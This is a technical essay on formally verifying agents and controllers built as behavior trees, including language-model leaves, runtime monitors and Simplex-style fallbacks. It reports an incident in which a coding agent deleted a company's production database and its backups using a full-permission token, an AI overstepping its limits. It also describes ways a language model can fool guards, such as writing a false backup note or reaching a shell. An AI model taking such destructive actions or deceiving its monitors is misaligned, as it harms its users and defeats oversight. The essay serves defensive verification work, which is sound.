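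The learned controller may run out of time inside the large region but outside G ∪ B. The 2018 version adds the condition that, from such a state, the model-based controller must take the system out of the large region in finite time, so that the safety controller can carry it to the small region. The revised theorem omits this condition, and its proof doesn't cover this case. The model-based controller could then keep the system in that part of the large region forever without reaching the goal.

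### Swinging up a pendulum

Sprague and Ögren tested their design on a simulated cart with a pole that swings freely from it. The pole starts hanging down, and the controller has to move the cart to swing the pole upright, then bring both to rest with the cart at the center of its track. The learned controller was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 50 nodes each. It was trained to imitate 354,918 examples, each pairing a state with the best control for it. The model-based controller came from earlier work by Srinivasan and colleagues, who had proved that it reaches the goal.

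The 2018 version reports how long each controller took and its total impulse, meaning the strength of the control input added up over time:

| Controller | Time (s) | Impulse (N·s) |
|---|---|---|
| best possible | 10.249 | 3.696 |
| neural network alone | 10.253 | 3.734 |
| model-based controller alone | 20.161 | 8.402 |
| behavior tree with all three | 14.785 | 4.479 |

The tree took 27 percent less time than the model-based controller and used 47 percent less impulse. The network alone did better than the tree, but nothing guarantees that it always will. In another simulation, the tree switched to the model-based controller after 10 seconds. The network alone needed a quarter of a second longer than that to finish in the table's run, so the same time limit could explain why the tree was slower, but Sprague and Ögren don't say which limit the table used. They also don't report how often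 the network failed. The experiment therefore shows how much time and impulse the design can save or add on one task, but the guarantee has to come from the proof.

That proof doesn't cover the pendulum simulation that demonstrates the safety controller. The model-based controller may move the cart up to π²(π + u) from the center, where u is the largest permitted control input. This is more than 31 units for any u. The proof requires the safety controller to intervene only beyond that distance, so that it never interrupts a successful swing. In the simulation, it intervenes at 4 units. The proof therefore doesn't rule out repeated interruptions, although the model-based controller may well stay within 4 units in practice.

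The revised version has a different problem. The distance limit holds if the model-based controller starts with the cart at rest and the pole hanging still, so the safety controller is supposed to bring the system to that state first. But the safety controller responds only to the cart's position and speed. The equations contain no friction, so a pole that is still swinging when the cart stops will keep swinging, and the safety controller may never bring the system to rest. A safety controller that also damped the pole's swing might solve this. The general theorem still holds, but its example doesn't fully meet its conditions, which suggests that engineers should check every handover as carefully as the controllers themselves.

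### The Simplex architecture

Engineers combined trusted and untrusted controllers long before anyone did so with behavior trees. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the Simplex architecture to about twenty years earlier. In this architecture, a decision module switches between an unverified advanced controller and a simpler one with a safety proof. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the simpler controller rolls the aircraft and pulls it up in a fixed maneuver, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

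The Simplex switching rule closely resembles Colledanchise and Ögren's. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a recovery region, the set of states from which the trusted controller can always keep the system safe. Because the system moves between checks, the switch has to happen before the system reaches the region's boundary. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to choose the margin, using the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step. This margin corresponds to the distance d. Simplex systems also need a rule for handing control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the trusted controller keeps control for a minimum time so that the system can settle, which serves a similar purpose to the two success regions. Simplex mainly addresses safety, while Sprague and Ögren's cost limit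 also ensures that the system eventually reaches its goal.

Both designs depend on measuring the state correctly. The robot that returns to its charger at 20 percent can tolerate a battery gauge that reads up to 5 points too high. In that case, the other task may keep control until the true level is just above 15 percent and then use almost 5 points more, leaving just over 10 percent, which is barely enough for the longest journey home. With a larger error, the robot could run out of power even though every controller worked as intended.

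The checks also have to run on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex guarantees safety only if the decision module and the safety controller run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can make the system unsafe. In a behavior tree, a leaf that takes twenty seconds to return has a similar effect, because the safety controller gets no tick until the leaf returns. The distance d then has to cover everything that can happen in those twenty seconds. The tree can't enforce the cost limit during the wait either, because it tests CostTooHigh only on a new tick.

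The unsafe region must also include states in which harm hasn't happened yet but is already unavoidable. A cart that is still on its track, for example, may be moving too fast for any controller to stop it before the end. The 2018 pendulum proof therefore requires a long braking distance beyond the point where the safety controller takes over.

It can be difficult to prove that a fallback works from every state in which it might have to start. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this advance proof with checks during operation. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), such designs check each proposed sequence of commands and use a stored safe one if the check doesn't finish in time. In one case study by Mehmood and colleagues,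 neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes proposed unsafe commands, but the checks prevented all collisions. This approach removes the need to trust even the fallback controller, but it requires a way to predict what a sequence of commands will do.

### Actions that take effect in one step

A drone has to descend through many heights before it hits the ground, so a guard can react on the way. Many digital actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message, have no such intermediate states. Reducing the step length can't create a margin for the guard to react in, because the smallest possible step is already the whole action.

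The safety argument still works if we replace the distance condition with the requirement that no action the leaf can take in one step leads from a state where it has control to an unsafe state. In the file-cleaning tree, the unsafe state is the one with neither the file nor a backup. ChooseAction has control only when a backup exists, and none of its three options touches the backup. Even the worst choice therefore leaves one copy, provided nothing else removes the backup between the check and the deletion. But if the leaf could run any command, it could delete both the file and the backup in the same tick. BackupExists would return failure at the next tick, but MakeBackup would have nothing left to copy.

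Messages are harder, because whether sending is safe depends on what the message contains. A guard that checks only the current state might confirm that the recipient is a customer, but it wouldn't notice that the message includes someone else's password. The guard has to check the message itself before anything is sent:

```
Sequence
├── WriteDraft      (language model)
├── DraftAllowed    (guard)
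└── SendDraft       (ordinary code)
```

WriteDraft only puts text on the blackboard, as a leaf in Kelley's Dendron library can, so a bad draft does no harm by itself. SendDraft has to send exactly the text that the guard checked. Simplex decision modules similarly check a proposed action before allowing it. For a robot, they can often calculate the next state from equations of motion. No comparable equations predict how a customer will react to a message, so the guard can enforce only rules it can test on the draft, such as a ban on text that matches a stored password.

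Once an agent has sent a bad message, a safety controller can usually do little more than send an apology. In Colledanchise and Ögren's terms, the region I cannot include any state after the message is sent, because no controller can recover from there. A drone falls if it stops acting, but an agent that stops before sending a message or deleting a file usually leaves things as they were. Doing nothing is therefore a safety controller that needs almost no proof, although it isn't safe if, for example, the message is an urgent warning.

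The guarantee of reaching the goal is harder to keep because doing nothing doesn't finish the task. Sprague and Ögren's design needs a second controller that provably finishes the job. For the file-cleaning tree, this could be a rule that archives the file after too many "keep" choices, as long as the archive has space and no other program has locked the file. For answering a complaint or repairing a program, there is usually no such controller, which is often why people use a language model. An agent can hand the task to a person, but there is no proven limit on how long that person will take.

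A resource limit is still useful without a proven fallback, because it can stop an agent that makes no progress. The engineer has to choose a measure that rises whatever the agent does. If it counts only completed calls to the language model, a call that never returns will keep the count from reaching the limit. Elapsed time avoids this problem, provided the leaf returns "running" while it waits so the tree can keep checking the clock.

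## Exact verification with a neural network in a leaf

Sprague and Ögren's guarantees hold whatever the learned controller does. If a network is small and has few possible inputs, an engineer can instead verify the network's own behavior. *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) extends BehaVerify to do this. A neuro-symbolic behavior tree is a behavior tree in which at least one leaf uses a neural network to determine its status or the value of a blackboard variable. The ticks, the other nodes and the temporal-logic requirements stay the same, so the only addition the model checker needs is a description of the network, which BehaVerify can provide as a table or as arithmetic.

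### Tables and arithmetic

In table mode, BehaVerify runs the network on every possible combination of inputs before verification starts. It writes the answers into the model as a lookup table, which replaces the network. For a drone on a grid, some of the rows might be:

```
drone at (0, 0), goal at (0, 1)  →  north
drone at (0, 0), goal at (1, 0)  →  east
drone at (0, 0), goal at (0, 0)  →  no move
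```

The table is exact for that network, but every input must have a finite range. The size of the network hardly matters, because the model checker works only with the inputs and outputs.

The symbolic modes write the network's arithmetic into the model. Each neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The 2025 version used fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. For example, to multiply 1.5 by 0.32 with three decimal places, a program would multiply 1,500 by 320 to get 480,000, then drop the last three digits to get 480, which stands for 0.48. BehaVerify does this with binary digits. If a product has more digits than the format allows, the result is wrong, so the user has to choose a large enough format.

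Serbinowska and colleagues compared the methods on a small grid. These are the times nuXmv needed to build the model and prove that the drone never enters an obstacle:

| Neurons | Fixed-point arithmetic | Table |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 s | 0.07 s |
| 200 | 96 s | 0.06 s |
| 300 | 153 s | 0.07 s |

Building the model took nearly all of the fixed-point method's time. A third method, which used floating-point numbers, was so slow that the paper omits its results.

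### A larger grid and an aircraft system

On a larger grid, the drone and its target had 6.25 million possible combinations of positions. With a table of that size, nuXmv proved in 29 seconds that the drone never enters an obstacle. The team also tried to prove that the drone always eventually reaches its target, but stopped the check after an hour without a result. On the small grid, the two proofs had taken similar times.

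The other large example is a simplified version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises the remote pilots of unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It gives one of five instructions: stay on course, or turn left or right, weakly or strongly. Engineers had originally compressed a large lookup table into 45 neural networks, so table mode partly reverses that compression. The simplified version assumes that both aircraft fly at the same height and needs only five of the networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The behavior tree chooses a network based on the previous instruction, and that network takes as input the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

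The team restricted these five inputs to whole numbers in a small region. Distances within 25 feet of 10,000, for example, gave 16,524 combinations, and nuXmv built and checked the model in about five seconds. Five requirements held, such as "after a strong left turn, the next instruction is a weak left turn". With 456,775 combinations, the team gave up after ten minutes of checking. Five tables of that size have fewer rows in total than the single table for the large grid, so the number of rows alone doesn't determine the difficulty. Serbinowska and colleagues suspect the difficulty arises because all five networks set the same variable.

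These results don't cover the fractional distances and speeds between the whole numbers. Serbinowska and colleagues also built a model in which the aircraft move, and proved that the aircraft stay at least 200 feet apart. But this model rounds positions heavily, lets aircraft change direction instantly, and checks the distance only every six seconds, so the aircraft could collide between checks. They call it a proof of concept that can't support any claim about the real system.

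### Two almost identical networks

In 2026, Serbinowska and colleagues repeated the drone experiment on a 10 by 10 grid with 22 obstacles. They trained two networks, each with one layer of 1,000 neurons, to replace a conventional route-planning algorithm. The input was the position of the drone and of its goal, and the output was one of the four directions or "no move". One network gave the right answer on all of its training data, and the other on 99.95 percent. BehaVerify turned each network into a table of 10,000 rows in about half a second, and nuXmv checked two requirements:

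| Requirement | Accuracy 1.0 | Accuracy 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|
| the drone never enters an obstacle | proved in 0.87 s | proved in 0.95 s |
| the drone always eventually reaches its goal, unless the goal is inside an obstacle | proved in 9.24 s | violated; check took 33.15 s |

In the counterexample, the second network kept choosing an action that made no progress, so the drone stopped short of its goal forever.

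If the training data contained each possible input at most once, this network gave no more than five wrong answers. Even these few errors can make a claim about all runs false. The model checker lets the environment place the goal in any cell, so every input that the drone can reach and the network gets wrong occurs in some run. One such input is enough to trap the drone because the network is deterministic. Once the drone has stopped, its position and goal stay the same, so the network repeats the wrong answer at every later tick.

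A rare error can matter in practice too. If a bad row traps the drone on one trip in a thousand, the drone has about a 63 percent chance of getting stuck within a thousand trips, and once stuck it never completes another trip.

Accuracy doesn't predict which requirement will fail. A wrong answer may only cause a detour, which violates neither requirement. Among the imperfect networks in the 2025 paper, one flew the drone into an obstacle and another left it stuck. One can look for collisions by checking whether each row of the table moves the drone into an obstacle. But whether the drone arrives depends on how the rows follow one another, so a test of the network alone would miss a failure to arrive.

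### Why a language model doesn't fit in a table

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ inputs, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. A computer testing a billion prompts per second for a billion years would cover fewer than 10²⁶. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but a proof about ChooseAction must still cover them, because someone could give the file a gibberish name.

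A fixed template with a few fields would make the table manageable. If the only fields were an age range with ten options and a file type with twenty, the table would have 200 rows. But the agent could then use the table instead of the language model while it runs.

Many agents also add their earlier steps to the prompt, so the history becomes part of the input. If an agent adds one of three answers at every tick, there are about 3.5 billion possible histories after twenty ticks. The model checker would have to treat each as a different state.

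If the agent samples its output, each row of the table contains a probability distribution instead of one answer. The model checker can then allow every answer with nonzero probability or calculate with the probabilities. Either way, it no longer has a single action to follow from each state.

If a hosted model's weights are unavailable, an engineer can't write out its arithmetic, and a table built by querying the model describes only the version that answered. *Sable* (2026) points out that a client can't tell which model produced a text, or whether the provider stored its weights with less precision than advertised. It develops a cryptographic proof that a particular model, with weights the provider has committed to, computed the answer. Earlier systems could produce such proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes per answer. Such a proof would show that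 the model is still the one an engineer examined, but not that its answer is safe.

### Asking only about the states that occur

A table needs rows only for situations that can arise. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses this to verify language models on small tasks. The program starts from the initial state, describes it in a prompt and asks the language model for an action. It adds every state that the action can lead to, then does the same for each new one. A model checker then calculates the exact probability of an accident. The program fixes the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same answer, and each prompt describes only the current state.

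One of the tasks is to cross a frozen lake, a 4 by 4 grid with four holes, where the agent often slips sideways. Four of the five language models fell into a hole with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained on the task. The fifth, Mistral, had a probability of zero, but only because it never left a group of four cells near the start, so it could not reach the goal six moves away. These were small open models with at most about 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

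The largest model that Gross and colleagues finished building had 691 states and took about 11 minutes to build, or one second per state. At that rate, the 6.25 million inputs of the large drone grid would take more than ten weeks on one machine. A small reasoning model, which generates reasoning text before answering, took over four hours for 17 states. Each result also applies only to the exact model, seed, prompt wording and answer-parsing program used. Wake and Wagle found that reordering a list of options can change a model's choice, so even a small edit to the prompt would require a new check.

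### Proofs about the transformer itself

Analyzing the arithmetic could cover many inputs at once without listing them. Language models are transformers, networks whose attention layers combine information from different tokens. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines how hard it is to determine whether any input makes a transformer encoder, which reads text but doesn't generate it, give a certain output. Proving that an encoder never gives a forbidden output requires answering this question. For an idealized class of encoders, no algorithm can answer it in every case. An algorithm can always answer it if the input has a maximum length or if the encoder calculates with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. However, Sälzer and colleagues consider a complete automatic method for fixed-bit encoders practically intractable. Their results concern the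 worst case and don't rule out methods that sometimes fail to find a proof.

Such methods calculate limits that the outputs can't exceed. If the limits satisfy the requirement, it holds, but if they don't, it may still hold. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested a new method of this kind on encoders with up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact language encoder with four. The encoders classify reviews as positive or negative, and the label had to stay the same when the numbers representing one word changed slightly. On six-layer encoders, the new method could prove this for changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. The requirement covers only small changes to one given sentence, not every possible text. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

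Verifying even a small part of a model is mathematically difficult. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, calculates how far the output of a single attention head can move when its inputs change. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 such heads. With five tokens, the calculation took a median of 22 seconds per case, and with thirteen tokens it took 382 seconds. Ataei also proved that the general problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The problem is easier when the only changes are token replacements from a fixed list, and the worst case for one head can then be computed exactly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends guarantees about attention through several layers, but demonstrates this only up to four layers of a synthetic transformer.

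*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) relates transformers to weighted automata, which are state machines with numbers on their transitions, so that existing methods for automata might apply to language models. It also gives a statistical test of whether two models have the same output distribution, up to a tolerance. Such a test might help detect that a model has been replaced, though not with certainty.

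### Bounds for one prompt at a time

Some recent methods handle large models by fixing the prompt and examining the possible responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of responses token by token. It always extends the most probable unfinished response, and an ordinary program checks each finished one. The total probability of the responses that passed is a lower bound on the probability that a response will pass, and one minus the total probability of those that failed is an upper bound.

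Wadhwa and colleagues tested their method on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and it took about two minutes per prompt. For one small model and a set of prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the lower and upper limits on the probability of a non-toxic response averaged 68 and 91 percent. The responses had at most 32 tokens, and longer responses require more computation. The method also needs the model's probabilities for the next token, so Wadhwa and colleagues say it doesn't work for models behind a provider's interface. It can't prove that a model never gives a bad response, because the lower limit would have to reach 100 percent and the method leaves many improbable responses unexamined.

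*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) examines a transformer small enough for every input to be listed. The transformer plans the manufacturing steps for a part, has a vocabulary of 53 tokens and accepts 7,840 different part descriptions. One version was 100 percent accurate on its test data when it always chose the most probable token, yet it gave over 9 percent of its probability to plans that it never produces this way. Not all of those plans are wrong, but an agent that samples its output will sometimes use one, and the test accuracy doesn't reflect this. Any violation the paper's method finds is one the model can produce, but because the method drops improbable branches, finding none doesn't prove that there are none.

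Neither method covers an agent that makes a series of decisions in a changing environment. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study in its selection that applied this kind of probabilistic model checking to the plans of language-model agents.

### Verifying a smaller network instead

A language model can also write the neural network before verification starts. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the weights of a small neural network number by number. A model checker then verifies the network in a model of the task. Different attempts may produce different networks, but each network stays fixed once written, so its proof remains valid. The system returns only verified networks, though it may fail to find one within the allowed attempts.

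The language model plays no part while the agent runs, just as when it writes a behavior tree. But the networks have to be small, because the language model must keep track of every weight, and they take a few numbers as input instead of text. They could steer a drone around obstacles, but they couldn't be used to decide from a file's contents whether to delete it.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of BehaVerify's developers, argues against making a large model the trusted core of a system. The paper cites severe problems of scale, and also of specification, since nobody can fully write down correct behavior for an open-ended model. It recommends proving properties of the parts around the model and of the interfaces through which the model's outputs reach them.

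## What can be proved when the language model may return anything

Zheng and colleagues advise proving properties of the parts around a large model. For a behavior tree, a simple way to do this is to replace the language-model leaf with a nondeterministic choice over every output that its interface permits, then run the model checker. The modified tree, called the arbitrary-choice model, contains no weights, prompts or probabilities, so one small proof can cover every language model that anyone might connect to the leaf. For the same reason, the proof cannot take into account how good a particular language model is.

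### From the arbitrary-choice model to the real agent

In the arbitrary-choice model, the ChooseAction leaf can return keep, archive or delete whenever it runs, whatever happened before. A real language model picks one of the three each time. If it returns keep, keep and then delete, the arbitrary-choice model has a run with the same answers. Every run of the real agent is therefore a run of the arbitrary-choice model, provided the rest of the description is right. So any requirement that holds in all runs of the arbitrary-choice model also holds in all runs of the agent.

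This argument doesn't depend on where the answers come from, so the proof remains valid if the developer rewrites the prompt, changes the sampling settings or switches providers. A language model's answer may depend on the whole history, which makes a lookup table impractical. The arbitrary-choice model doesn't need to record the history, because it permits every answer after every history. The proof also holds under random sampling, because each run contains one series of answers and the proof covers every series. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes the similar point that a stochastic agent can be made deterministic by giving it random bits as extra input.

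Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, turned the argument into a machine-checked theorem. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and represent the language model as a procedure without a body. Dafny has only the type of the procedure's result, so it must prove the requirement for every value of that type. The theorem connects an abstract description of the agent software, for which the safety policy is proved, with a concrete one that is closer to the program. The engineer defines which abstract states correspond to which concrete states, and then has to prove three things:

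- The two initial states correspond.
- For every concrete step, the abstract description has a step with the same action that leads to a corresponding state.
- If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the concrete step.

Each concrete run then matches, step by step, an abstract run with the same actions. Every abstract run obeys the policy, so every concrete run does too.

Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for language-model agents. They proved that the agent reads only files in its workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a maximum number of steps. Dafny needed only 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the software, partly because the proof doesn't include the language model.

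*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to workflow graphs, in which arrows connect the steps of an agent's work. Wherever a language model chooses which arrow to follow, the program treats every choice as possible. To check that a person approves every use of a sensitive tool, it removes all the human steps from the graph and searches for a route from the start to the tool. Any route it finds bypasses approval. In one of the 18 test workflows, a check of all paths found an email draft that no person reviewed, a problem that ten random runs of the workflow had not revealed.

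### Why "a good run exists" doesn't carry over

As with the drone that can fly only north and south, a claim that some run exists may depend on a run that is possible in the arbitrary-choice model but not in the real system. For example, AG EF done, "the agent can always still archive or delete the file", is true of the arbitrary-choice model because "archive" is among the options. But if the connected language model always answers "keep", which the interface allows, the run that made the claim true never occurs. Finding out whether a particular language model can reach a goal requires examining that language model, as Gross and colleagues did on their frozen lake.

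But if no run of the arbitrary-choice model reaches the goal, the agent cannot reach it with any language model. Xavier and colleagues describe an email agent whose developer forgot to connect the step that drafts normal-priority replies to the step that sends them. The agent could not send those replies, however capable its language model was.

| Result in the arbitrary-choice model | What follows for the real agent |
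|---|---|
| all runs satisfy the requirement | the requirement holds |
| some run violates the requirement | it may or may not happen |
| some run reaches the goal | it may or may not happen |
| no run reaches the goal | the agent can't reach the goal |

A violation in the second row may be a false alarm, because it may depend on an answer the language model would never give. Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens with their program. Reporting the violation is still useful because it shows where safety depends only on the language model's answers.

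### The file-cleaning tree in 24 states

The file-cleaning tree is small enough to verify by hand. A state has three variables: whether a backup exists, how often ChooseAction has answered "keep" (from 0 to 3, where the counter stops), and whether the file is present, archived or deleted. That makes 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 states. For now, no leaf reads the counter. Assume also that the leaves' actions succeed, that no other program touches the files, and that the agent stops once the file has gone to the archive or the bin. These are all the possible steps:

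| State before the tick | Event | Change |
|---|---|---|
| no backup, file present | MakeBackup copies the file | a backup exists |
| backup, file present | keep | the counter rises by one, up to 3 |
| backup, file present | archive | the file is in the archive |
| backup, file present | delete | the file is in the bin |
| file archived or deleted | none | none |

In BehaVerify, the engineer would write the arbitrary choice as an update that lists all three values, as Serbinowska and colleagues did with the drone's four directions.

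The run starts with no backup, the counter at 0 and the file present. From there the agent can reach 13 of the 24 states: the initial one, four with a backup and the file present (one for each value of the counter), four with the file archived and four with it deleted.

The requirement "delete only if a backup exists", G (delete → backup), holds because only one row of the table deletes the file, and that row requires a backup at the start of the tick. The proof doesn't assume that MakeBackup succeeds. If the disk is full, the agent tries to make a backup at every tick and never deletes anything.

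A stronger requirement also holds: whenever the file is deleted, a backup still exists afterwards. Proving this requires both the guard and the fact that no row of the table removes a backup.

The requirement that the file is eventually archived or deleted, written F done, fails. In the counterexample, the agent makes a backup at the first tick and answers "keep" at every later tick. After the fourth tick, the counter is at 3 and the state never changes again.

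A good language model might never do this, but the proof can't assume that. Like the randomly flying drone, the agent will finish with probability one if every call has at least some fixed chance of returning a different answer. With random sampling turned off, the model may repeat the same answer forever, like the drone with the imperfect neural network.

### A bound of five ticks

The engineer can restore progress with a branch of ordinary code that archives the file after three "keep" answers:

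```
Selector
├── Sequence
│   ├── BackupExists         (guard)
│   └── Selector
│       ├── Sequence
│       │   ├── ThreeKeeps   (is the counter at 3?)
│       │   └── ArchiveFile  (ordinary code)
│       └── ChooseAction     (keep, archive or delete)
└── MakeBackup
```

ArchiveFile has the same role as the model-based controller in Sprague and Ögren's design, because it finishes the task once the language model has used up its attempts. Like ChooseAction, it runs only if BackupExists succeeds, so the backup requirement still holds.

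To find the longest possible run, start from the end. With a backup and the counter at 3, the next tick archives the file, so one tick is left. With the counter at 2, the worst answer is "keep", which leads to the state with one tick left, and so on:

| State, with the file still present | Worst case in the next tick | Ticks left at most |
|---|---|---|
| backup, counter at 3 | ArchiveFile archives the file | 1 |
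| backup, counter at 2 | keep | 2 |
| backup, counter at 1 | keep | 3 |
| backup, counter at 0 | keep | 4 |
| no backup, counter at 0 | MakeBackup copies the file | 5 |

The file therefore goes to the archive or the bin within five ticks, whatever the language model returns. The last column falls by at least one at every tick, so it is the measure of remaining work that a liveness proof needs.

The bound depends on more assumptions than the backup requirement does. The coded actions have to succeed. If another program keeps the file locked, ArchiveFile fails and the inner selector runs ChooseAction again. This may repeat forever, although the agent still never deletes the file without a backup. The backup also has to stay in place. If another program removed it after every tick, the agent would spend every tick making a new one.

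A call that times out has to count as "keep", or a provider's outage could stop the counter from ever reaching 3. Invalid answers also have to count as "keep", or the language model could return them forever, and each tick would only copy the file again.

The five-tick bound holds only if each call ends in the tick in which it began. If ChooseAction returns running while it waits, and each call takes at most T ticks, the bound is 3T + 2 ticks. With ten ticks per second and a timeout of twenty seconds, T is 200, so the agent finishes within 602 ticks, or about a minute.

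### A command shell behind the guard

These proofs apply to the real agent only if four conditions hold:

- The language model affects the world only through its typed output.
- Code turns any other output into a failure.
- Guards use ordinary code to read the real state.
- Whatever a guard has checked is still true when the action takes effect.

The first condition is the easiest to lose. Suppose a developer adds a fourth option to ChooseAction, "run this command", because some files need unpacking first. BackupExists still runs first, but a command can delete the backup together with the file, which violates the stronger requirement. A command can also set the counter back to 0, so the five-tick bound no longer holds, or start a background program that deletes the file later, when no guard is running. An accurate arbitrary-choice model would have to let a single tick lead from a state with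 a backup and the file present to any of the 24 states, and hardly any useful requirement could still be proved. Moon and Varshney write that a general-purpose shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". Any protection then has to come from restrictions on the shell itself.

In April 2026, something like this happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered mismatched credentials while working in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, which deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, shows the command,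 a single web request with a valid access token. According to Railway's chief executive, the token had full permissions. Railway restored the data from separate backups and changed its software so that such deletions take effect only after a delay.

A guard like BackupExists would not have prevented this, because it would have found the backups and the next request would have deleted them along with the data. A short list of approved tools would not have helped either while the agent could also read the token and send its own web requests. Railway's delay does help, because it gives people time to stop a deletion that would otherwise be immediate.

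A containment proof shows that none of the permitted actions breaks the rule, without predicting what the agent will do. With three actions and 24 states, the proof takes a few lines. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and permissions in language-model agents, compares predicting an agent's behavior to the halting problem and concludes, too broadly, that nobody can quantify the risks in advance. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* argues that safety can't be verified for agents that write programs and run them. The undecidability results are a good reason not to give the leaf access to a shell.

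An interface can be too wide even without a shell. Suppose ChooseAction also returns the name of the file to act on. If BackupExists runs first, it may check a different file from the one the language model returns. BackupExists therefore has to run after the answer arrives and check the file named in it.

### Invalid answers and unreliable guards

A language model asked for one of three words may reply "Archive it, I think". The leaf should treat this as invalid, increment the counter and return failure. It must not pass the text on. If the leaf pastes the answer into a system command, a second command in the reply will also run, which gives the model shell access again despite the typed interface. Moon and Varshney therefore count the program that reads the answers among the parts one has to trust, although it only has to return a permitted value, which need not be the right one.

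The arbitrary-choice model has to include failure as a possible result. In this tree a failure only leads to another backup, but if the selector's next child were a leaf that deletes old files, a nonsensical reply would trigger a deletion. The arbitrary-choice model also has to account for rejections by an outside check. *LEANGUARD* (2026) places a verified check between the language model and its tools, and a rejected call can go back to the language model for correction. Without a limit on these corrections, an agent could keep submitting forbidden calls and never finish, even though every rejection is correct.

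A guard can also fail less visibly, when it relies on information that the language model can write. Suppose a language-model leaf replaces MakeBackup and writes "backup complete" on the blackboard without copying anything, and BackupExists reads this note instead of checking the disk. At the next tick the guard succeeds, and ChooseAction can delete the only copy. The requirement is then violated on the disk, although the blackboard shows it as met. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves by induction that every state an agent can reach is safe, even if its language model is hostile. The proof assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the language model can neither read nor write the monitor's state.

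The problem is worse when a language model evaluates the guard, for instance by reading a list of files and deciding whether one of them is a backup. In the arbitrary-choice model, such a guard may succeed at any time. A counterexample then takes only one tick, in which there is no backup, the guard succeeds, and ChooseAction deletes the file. The proof fails in the same way even if the guard is right 99.9 percent of the time.

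A language-model guard can still be useful in addition to the coded one. If a sequence ticks BackupExists first and then asks a language model whether anybody still needs the file, the second check can only block deletions that the first would have allowed. The proof of the backup requirement still holds, and the extra check may prevent some bad deletions. The five-tick bound still holds only if the counter includes these refusals and the check can't block ArchiveFile.

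Proofs about human approval are limited in the same way. The verified core in *Agenra* (2026) checks that an approval exists and uses it up before the tool runs, but it doesn't check whether the reviewer judged correctly.

### Twenty seconds between check and deletion

BehaVerify's assumption that the environment doesn't change during a tick becomes unrealistic if a leaf holds up the tick for twenty seconds while it waits for a language model:

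| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | BackupExists finds a backup, and ChooseAction sends its request |
| 12 s | another program removes old backups to free up space |
| 20 s | the answer "delete" arrives, and ChooseAction deletes the file |

Both copies are now gone, but G (delete → backup) still holds for this run because *backup* refers to the start of the tick. The formula expresses what the engineer wanted only if ticks are short.

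Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in 66 tasks for language-model agents, such as banking, travel and office work. In 56 of them, an early step reads something that a later step assumes hasn't changed. Such a task goes wrong only if what was read changes between the two steps. Rewriting the users' instructions to discourage such plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Combining the check and the action into one tool worked better, because the agent no longer consults the language model between them. In one test environment, this cut the average time between check and action from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

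*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten web-browsing agents on pages that change while the language model is planning. In one case, the instruction was to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600. The page showed $500 when the agent read it and $700 by the time the agent clicked. All ten agents failed on at least one of three kinds of change: a different layout, different data, or something that had expired. Agents that select a button by its identity instead of its screen position often coped with new layouts, but not with new prices.

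The proposed remedy is to record changes to the page during planning and check the record just before acting. If anything relevant has changed, the agent cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the gap between checking the page and acting on it from seconds to about a tenth of a second, but can't remove it, because a browser offers no way to freeze a page while an agent acts. A page that never stops changing could also block the agent indefinitely.

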